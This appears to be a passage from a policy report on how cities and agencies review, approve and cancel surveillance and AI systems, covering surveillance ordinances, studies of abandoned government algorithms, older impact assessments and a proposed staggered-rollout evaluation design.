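Vendors declined to break down accuracy by demographic group, to disclose whether their training data included copyrighted material, or to say whether they would train on the city's data. Cities had to sign contracts before they could use systems behind a paywall, and several employees regretted those contracts after problems appeared. When vendors did answer questions, staff often couldn't interpret the answers. A privacy specialist asked how anyone would know whether a reported accuracy figure was good. The benefits office can compare such a figure with its caseworkers' 20 errors per hundred checks, but only because it measured them.

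Johnson and colleagues doubt that purchasing power alone will change how vendors behave, and suggest giving AI reviewers explicit authority to reject a system. This would cost little, but it wouldn't help with the free tools and small purchases that no reviewer sees.

### Surveillance ordinances

A city can buy technology for one purpose and end up using it for another. In 2016 San Diego began installing more than 3,000 streetlights with cameras and sensors to save energy and improve parking and traffic. It later emerged that police had used the footage to investigate crimes, and in September 2020 the mayor had the cameras and sensors switched off until the city had a surveillance law, according to Cities Today, a news site for local government. The lights also cost twice the projected amount. A test of whether San Diego needed to save electricity would not have covered police use of the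 footage.

Such discoveries have led a number of US cities to pass surveillance ordinances, local laws that require a department to get the elected council's approval before acquiring or using a surveillance technology. Seattle acted after activists learned in 2012 that its police had acquired drones and a network that could track phones. Oakland's ordinance grew out of a fight over a $10.9 million centre that would have linked more than 700 cameras with plate readers and other equipment across the city. By January 2022, seven jurisdictions in California and 15 elsewhere had passed such ordinances, according to *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet that draws on work by the advocacy group Secure Justice.

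Many laws requiring council approval follow a model bill from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Under the bill, a department that wants to use a technology publishes an impact report on what it does and whom it affects, and a use policy that sets binding limits. The council may approve the proposal only if it decides that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil rights, and that the technology won't discriminate. This decision resembles the last step of the proportionality test, except that elected politicians make it instead of judges.

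Oakland's ordinance goes further by also requiring the council to decide that no alternative with a lower cost or less effect on civil liberties would be as effective. This is a necessity test, and a body outside the department applies it before use. The words "as effective" make the test easier to pass, as they do in New Zealand's biometrics code.

San Francisco's ordinance likewise requires impact reports, use policies, annual reports and approval by the Board of Supervisors. It lets people sue over violations and bans facial recognition, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. Oakland added its own ban on facial recognition in 2019. New York's law only requires the police to publish information about their technology, because the city charter doesn't let the council reject the technology, according to Restore the Fourth's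 *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*.

The hypothetical benefits office might not need council approval in any of these cities. Many ordinances define surveillance technology as an electronic surveillance device, hardware or software that can collect information about people, and it is debatable whether a model that scores existing claims fits. The Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing in One Post* notes that it is hard to write a definition that covers future technology and is still narrow enough to apply. San Francisco's departments first listed more than 180 technologies, and dozens turned out not to fall under the ordinance.

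### An application for plate readers

Suppose the police in an invented city with Oakland's rules want 50 cameras that read license plates and check them against a list of stolen cars.

1. The police write the impact report and the use policy. They expect the cameras to cost $150,000 a year and to help recover 120 more cars. They want to keep every plate for a year and share the data with other police forces.
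2. A privacy commission of residents and specialists discusses both documents in public. It notices that the cameras will record three million plates a month, and that perhaps one in 1,000 will match the list. It asks why the police need to keep the other 999.
3. A member raises a real case from San Francisco. A plate reader misread one digit of Denise Green's license plate, no officer checked it, and seven officers pulled Green from the car at gunpoint. The city paid $495,000. The commission wants officers to confirm each plate by eye before they stop anyone.
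4. The commission recommends approval if the police delete plates that don't match after one day, confirm each alert, and share data only for named cases.
5. The council holds a hearing and votes. If a majority isn't persuaded, the police can't buy the cameras.
6. Each year the police report on use, costs and complaints. The council can change the policy or end the use.

The police would have to consider alternatives, such as two more detectives or cameras only where thieves take most cars. They could reply that neither would recover as many cars, and few councillors could check that claim. A commission can more easily propose a narrower version of the same product. Limiting storage to one day would remove nearly all of the stored data and probably give up little of the benefit, because an alert about a stolen car is most useful within minutes. The procedure is therefore much more likely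 to narrow a proposal than to replace it. A one-day limit would work less well if the police wanted the cameras to investigate murders, since old records are valuable for that.

### The approval record

From June 2016 to January 2022, elected bodies in seven California jurisdictions permanently rejected one proposal out of roughly 190. That total is an estimate based on Santa Clara County's policies for more than 130 types of technology and about ten in each of the other six jurisdictions. The elected bodies sent several proposals back for more analysis or changes, and most proposals passed after several amendments to the use policy. They never ordered a department to stop using equipment it already had.

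The fact sheet does not count proposals that departments withdrew or never submitted, and the ordinances may have most effect on those. It was also written to persuade Portland, Oregon, to pass an ordinance, so a low rejection rate helped its case by suggesting that departments could work under the rules. It quotes a manager in Oakland's transport department saying that the ordinance helped proposals "sail through the City Council with unanimous votes".

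Critics who want to abolish police surveillance see the same record as proof that councils rubber-stamp proposals. That is too harsh if the amendments were substantial, but nobody has published a comparison of the policies before and after review. Limiting how long police keep data can protect more people than refusing one camera. Still, the councils probably didn't look very hard for alternatives, because it is hard to believe that only one of nearly 200 proposals had an alternative that was as effective and less harmful.

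Councils without an ordinance have also refused contracts, using only their power to vote on them. Around the time Oakland passed its law, Alameda, San Pablo and Culver City turned down contracts for license plate readers with a company that shared data with federal immigration authorities, according to Nicole Ozer of the ACLU of California.

### Ways around the council

Police have sometimes ignored these laws. Seattle passed its first one in 2013, and months later an activist found that the police had not submitted any technology for approval. In 2016 journalists revealed that the department had secretly bought Geofeedia, software that tracks people through their social media posts, and the city's chief technology officer thought the purchase might have broken the law. Seattle replaced the law with a stronger one in 2017.

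Lawmakers also write exceptions. The Tenth Amendment Center (2022), a group that campaigns against federal power, complained that the ordinance San Diego's council passed in August 2022 exempts local officers who serve on federal task forces. The exemption matters because residents often worry most about what federal agencies do with local data. San Diego's departments also got a one-year grace period.

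San Francisco's voters weakened the city's surveillance technology law in March 2024. Proposition E lets the police use a new technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for it. So the Board of Supervisors reviews the tool only after officers have come to rely on it, and rejecting the policy would mean taking the tool away from them.

### Cancelled contracts in 2026

The clearest recent reversals concern Flock Safety, a company that sells plate-reading cameras. In October 2026, San Diego councillor Stephen Whitburn came out against the city's contract, which gave opponents a majority (McWhinney, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*, 2026). A committee then voted unanimously to advance the cancellation, and the full council dropped the cameras on November 16 (McWhinney, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*, 2026). San Diego is the largest city to drop Flock's cameras,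 according to a report on a conservative website (Charles, *This City Just Became the Largest to Nuke Flock Safety Cameras*, 2026).

The ordinance may have helped by forcing the police to publish information that opponents could use. But it had been law for four years, and the vote depended on a change in the politics. In Pflugerville, Texas, councillors passed rules on AI, surveillance tools and data sharing in October 2026, after the city had cancelled its own Flock contract, according to Leh (2026), in *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*.

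## What stops government AI systems

Researchers have collected cases of cancelled AI systems to learn why they ended. Most of these systems were already in use, and their owners usually gave them up because they worked badly or because critics had made them hard to defend.

### When systems stop

For *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues worked with the Data Justice Lab, a research group, to list 61 automated government systems that had been paused, cancelled or banned in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. They asked experts for examples, searched news reports and official documents, studied 12 cases closely and interviewed 23 people. They gathered the cases in 2020, before chatbots spread through government offices, so the list is now historical.

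Eighteen of the 61 cases were bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, many of them on facial recognition. Some of the police forces involved may already have tried the technology without saying so. Of the other 43 systems, agencies stopped 31 after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development.

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, found the same pattern in newer cases. They searched the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of harmful or controversial uses of AI, which held 2,109 entries in October 2025. They kept the 143 entries whose recorded response included a word such as "suspension" or "scrapped", then removed 52, for example because the owner had only updated the system or had brought it back. Of the remaining 91, 77 ended after deployment, about five at the proposal stage and about five during a pilot.

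The database covers companies as well as governments, so not all 91 systems are government systems. The 4% figure (91 out of 2,109) is also not the rate at which owners abandon AI systems. The database includes only systems that went wrong in public, and an entry may not mention that the owner quietly dropped the system months later.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms from before 2024. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems and were still using 16. The 60% abandonment rate doesn't measure how often campaigns succeed, because the researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation and counted a product as abandoned if one customer had dropped it. PredPol, a predictive policing product, counts as abandoned although dozens of US police departments had used it and not all of them stopped.

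Individual cases show what happens when a system is stopped late. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Ending it took three years and a court ruling, after which officials scrambled to set up another way of assessing people. In Idaho, lawyers spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to win a settlement over a similar system. Most owners never reviewed the decisions their abandoned system had influenced, so families harmed by a faulty score usually got no remedy.

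Missouri published its plans for a home care algorithm before using it. This gave legal aid groups time to work with researchers and nurses to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients, even though these outsiders had no power to refuse the system. Johnson and colleagues found that owners who gave notice this early sometimes dropped the system before it could hurt anyone.

### Why they stop

Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who build, commission or monitor AI, to find projects that never reached the news. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects. The table compares the reasons those 12 were abandoned with the reasons in the incident database. A case can have several reasons.

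| Reason | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (12 abandoned projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as bias or privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from people outside the project team | 48 | 6 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 38 | 1 |
| Technical problems, such as poor data or performance | 26 | 11 |
| Lack of money, staff or computing power | 4 | 6 |
| Organisational problems, such as changed priorities | 3 | 8 |

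The database counts are approximate, because the paper's summary table gives 37 legal cases instead of 38 and ten organisational cases instead of three. Public cases end because of ethics and law, while the projects in the survey mostly ended because of data, priorities and money, and this difference is far larger than the discrepancies in the counts.

Part of the difference is real, since a system that never goes live can't discriminate against anyone. But the sources also differ because one records accounts from journalists and campaigners, who describe harm, and the other from developers, who describe problems they had at work. Stanford University withdrew a language model called Alpaca after critics objected to its false statements, but a university spokesperson publicly mentioned the cost of keeping it online, and either reason could have been enough.

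The category covering the 38 legal cases includes concerns about data protection and anti-discrimination law, most of which applies whether or not an agency has to assess a system first, so the 38 are not a count of systems that failed a required assessment. Redden and colleagues counted 19 government systems that ended partly through legal action, and nine of those involved city councils passing bans on facial recognition or predictive policing.

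The most common reason for stopping a system, in 31 of the 61 cases, was that officials or politicians doubted whether it worked. Protest or criticism from civil society played a part in 26 cases, critical media coverage in 24 and a critical review by a government body in 12. These categories overlap, and nearly every system that a government body criticised had also received critical media coverage.

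The list has no entry for systems that an agency turned out not to need. Chappidi and Singh's nearest category is projects that were badly scoped or unsuited to AI, which they class as an organisational problem. So these studies contain a fair amount of evidence that doubts about fitness for purpose stop systems, but hardly any that doubts about necessity do.

Police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg commissioned an independent review of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, while still trialling it, and the findings contributed to their decision not to adopt it. Amsterdam's Smart Check also ended after a live test. An Italian algorithm for assigning teachers to schools had no such check before use. Auditors later criticised it as bombastic and hard to maintain, and nobody had the technical expertise to evaluate it properly.

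A stop may also be temporary. Malta halted a video surveillance programme, then appointed a new board to oversee it years later. One respondent in the survey had abandoned a chatbot for public assistance applications but would reconsider it if staff had more time. Because the obstacle was staff time, the project could return without anyone having asked whether the chatbot was necessary.

### Inside the agencies

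For *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) interviewed the people who make decisions about government AI systems. They identified 19 US state and local agencies that had used or considered AI in services such as child welfare. Four replied and three took part. The 16 interviewees were six agency leaders, six developers or analysts, and four people from frontline services. Most of the tools they discussed predict risk, so the interviews provide little evidence about the chatbots and assistants that agencies have adopted since.

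One agency built a tool to score reports of possible child maltreatment but never used it because a director objected. Child services had once investigated the director's own family, and the director, who was from a minority group and had been a teenage parent, doubted the score would have helped. The developers' manager thought it would have, because the family would have scored as very low risk.

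The director may have been right to stop the tool, but neither of them seems to have had evidence about families like that one. The agency could have run the tool on old cases involving teenage parents and compared its scores with what happened next. A formal test before deployment would have required the developers to make that comparison, and the results might have justified keeping the tool as easily as stopping it.

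Lawyers stopped or discouraged other projects. Some leaders and developers told Kawakami and colleagues that attorneys had advised them not to build a decision-making tool because its scores might be used as evidence against the agency in court. That advice protects the agency, but a family might have been better off with the tool. One leader avoided attorneys altogether, complaining that "They only consider the risks and not the benefits." That leader's agency would probably make a different decision about the same software than an agency that consults attorneys.

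Caseworkers had much less influence. Leaders mostly attributed caseworkers' doubts to a poor understanding of AI and tried to convince them of its value. But the caseworkers' complaints included the extra data entry that a tool would need to work well. Agencies usually consulted them at the pilot stage, after the developers had chosen what the model would predict. That is too late for a necessity test, because caseworkers are most likely to know of a cheaper way to solve the problem.

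Interviews with three agencies that agreed to talk can't show how common any of this is, but the survey results are consistent with the interviews. Most of Chappidi and Singh's respondents reported no formal process for deciding whether to build an AI system.

### Decisions without a record

Outsiders know about the child maltreatment tool only because a manager mentioned it in an anonymous interview. It hurt nobody and made no headlines, so people compiling an incident database would have no reason to list it. There is even less evidence when an official reads an assessment form, realises that a plan will fail and never proposes it.

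Some adoptions are also hidden. Council members and key officials in New Orleans didn't know about the partnership under which Palantir donated its policing software, according to Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?*. They also wouldn't have known if the police had quietly stopped using it.

An invented example shows how this can mislead. Officials in two countries each plan 100 AI systems. The first country has a gate, and its officials drop 30 plans while completing the assessment. They launch the other 70 and cancel seven after scandals. The second country has no gate, so its officials launch all 100 and cancel ten after scandals. The gate stopped 30 systems, but an incident database would list only the 17 cancellations after launch, so a reader might conclude that gates never stop anything.

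It is just as easy to credit a gate with cancellations it didn't cause. Suppose the first country's officials would have dropped the same 30 plans anyway, for lack of data or money. Its government could still announce that the gate had prevented 30 bad systems. To tell whether the gate stopped the plans, researchers need to know what similar agencies do without one, and none of these studies includes that comparison. The US deadline of April 2026 doesn't provide it either, because it applied to all the agencies at once.

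### What older assessments changed

Agencies have long worked with two older kinds of assessment. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to describe the effects and alternatives before taking any action that would significantly harm or change the environment. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires them to complete a privacy impact assessment before developing or buying technology that handles personal information. Bamberger and Mulligan (2008) compared the two in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*.

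Many agencies resisted the environmental rules at first, and a 1976 study of 20 agencies found very uneven compliance. Compliance improved under two kinds of oversight that the law hadn't provided for. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued three rounds of increasingly detailed guidelines, and courts ordered agencies to comply and blocked projects until they did. Campaigners could use the published statements to find projects worth challenging.

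Agencies changed their internal procedures as a result, and their own staff credited this oversight. That doesn't show that projects changed, and Bamberger and Mulligan don't count the roads or dams that agencies moved or gave up. The council reviewed the law after 25 years and called it a success, but it was judging a system that it ran. The oversight weakened in 2025, when the council withdrew its regulations and the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies in these cases.

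Privacy assessments got much less oversight. OMB required agencies to discuss alternatives, explain the final design and state which choices resulted from the assessment. But agencies reported that 16% of the systems that needed an assessment had no complete or current one. The share was 76% at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

Bamberger and Mulligan studied two departments that wanted to put the same technology in travel documents, a chip that machines can read by radio from a distance.

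| | State Department: electronic passport | DHS: border entry and exit forms |
|---|---|---|
| Data on the chip | The holder's details and photo, at first unencrypted | A number that linked to a database |
| Privacy assessment | Under two pages, with no mention of the radio chip or its risks | Two assessments totalling more than 40 pages, with threats and safeguards |
| Outside views | Criticism after the department had published its proposal | Meetings with privacy and immigration groups, which influenced later assessments |
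| Outcome | Adopted a year late, with shielding, a locking code and encryption | Abandoned in 2007 |

In January 2003, State Department staff discussed the danger of strangers secretly reading the radio chips in passports, but the department didn't ask for tests until February 2005, months after it had finished the assessment. Public criticism then led to real improvements, but by that stage critics could only get protections added to the chips. The department never properly considered whether passports needed radio chips at all.

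The DHS case looks like one where review before deployment worked, and according to the paper, the privacy assessments greatly helped to end the project. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the two documents differed. DHS said it dropped the chips because they didn't work for their main purpose. A month earlier, Congress's audit office had reported that the technology couldn't confirm that the visitor who left was the same person who had entered. The audit might have ended the project without any privacy assessment.

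Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the better DHS assessments to the department's structure, culture and expertise. DHS had a chief privacy officer who sought out critics, and an advisory committee, Congress and the public kept asking about the programme. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2008) told the Senate that most State Department assessments were one or two pages long, while those at agencies such as DHS were 25 to 35, so the passport assessment was probably typical of the State Department. But DHS also had one of the worst records for completing assessments, which suggests that even a good privacy officer could not cover every programme.

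The rules did not fix the problem over time. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024), a campaign group that has sued agencies over missing assessments, still complained of a "consistent failure" to comply. In 2025, ICE launched Mobile Fortify without a full assessment.

### How far the lessons carry over

Court review did more for environmental assessments than any other condition, and it is the hardest to reproduce for AI. People who live near a planned motorway can see the plans and sue, but benefit claimants usually can't tell whether a system has scored them, which is why two individuals couldn't sue over SyRI. Nobody had challenged a privacy assessment in court by 2008. Campaigners who asked a court for draft assessments lost because the judge treated drafts as part of an unfinished decision. To make court review work for AI, governments would have to publish assessments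 early and tell people when a system has scored them.

Detailed central guidance and in-house experts are easier to transfer, and they may explain why Dutch organisations wrote better privacy assessments than human rights ones. A government could create similar expertise for AI without passing a new law, but a specialist who answers to the head of the project would lack the independence that seems to have mattered at DHS.

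A dam takes years to plan and stays where it is, whereas a vendor can change an AI system soon after the agency has assessed it. The agency can at least switch the software off, as long as it has kept another way of doing the work.

The questions on the form probably matter too. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023), 38 university students each completed one of three real forms, from Canada's government, a US government council or Microsoft, for an imaginary video chatbot. Afterwards, half of the students chose a different value, such as safety or fairness, as the most urgent one for the product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5. Students also raised new issues that matched their own form. For example, some students with the US form worried about children, and only that form asked about them.

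The study had no control group, so an 80-minute discussion without the form might have had the same effect. The students also had no budget or career that depended on the chatbot. Still, a form with a question about alternatives will probably lead some teams to think of one.

### A design that would give an answer

A government that plans to require necessity tests could start the requirement at different times in different agencies. Suppose it has 40 agencies. For the first year, every agency records each AI proposal in a confidential register as soon as staff ask for time or money to work on it, and later records what happened to it. The government then draws lots to choose 20 agencies that must complete necessity tests from the second year. The other 20 must do so from the third.

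During the second year, both groups face the same new models, budgets and headlines, but only one has the gate. Researchers can then calculate:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{gated}_{\text{after}} - \text{gated}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{ungated}_{\text{after}} - \text{ungated}_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose both groups of agencies dropped 20% of their proposals in the first year, and in the second year the gated agencies dropped 35% and the others 25%. The gate's estimated effect would be (35 − 20) − (25 − 20), or 10 percentage points. The other 5 points of the gated agencies' increase would have happened without the gate, perhaps because budgets were tight.

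The register needs many proposals. With 100 in each group each year, chance alone would produce a gap of 10 points or more about a quarter of the time, and with 500, about 1% of the time. Proposals from the same agency tend to have the same outcome because the same director decides on them, so the real study would need more than 500 per group each year.

Agencies could also distort the result by rushing systems out before their start date, no longer registering weak proposals once the gate applied, or describing a model as ordinary software. Drawing the proposals from budget requests and purchase orders, which agencies already have to file, would reduce the last two problems but would miss free tools. Researchers should count registered proposals as well as dropped ones, since a sudden fall in registrations could mean either that the gate deters bad ideas or that staff are hiding them.

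A higher share of dropped proposals isn't automatically good, because a gate that stopped every system would score best on that measure. The hypothetical benefits office might drop its model and adopt the simpler form, or it might do nothing. An independent panel could therefore review a random sample of dropped and approved proposals without knowing which agencies had the gate. The panel would judge whether each problem was solved some other way, how long people waited, and how many mistakes the agency made.

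Governments have mostly not staggered these requirements in a way that would let researchers measure their effects. Australia's deadlines are the same for all covered agencies, and the EU's deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems will also apply to them all at once. But American cities passed their surveillance ordinances in different years, so researchers could use council minutes and payment records to compare purchases in cities that already had an ordinance with purchases in cities that adopted one later. This comparison would be weaker than choosing the early adopters by lot, because cities that pass such laws early are probably more suspicious of surveillance to begin with, but the records already exist.
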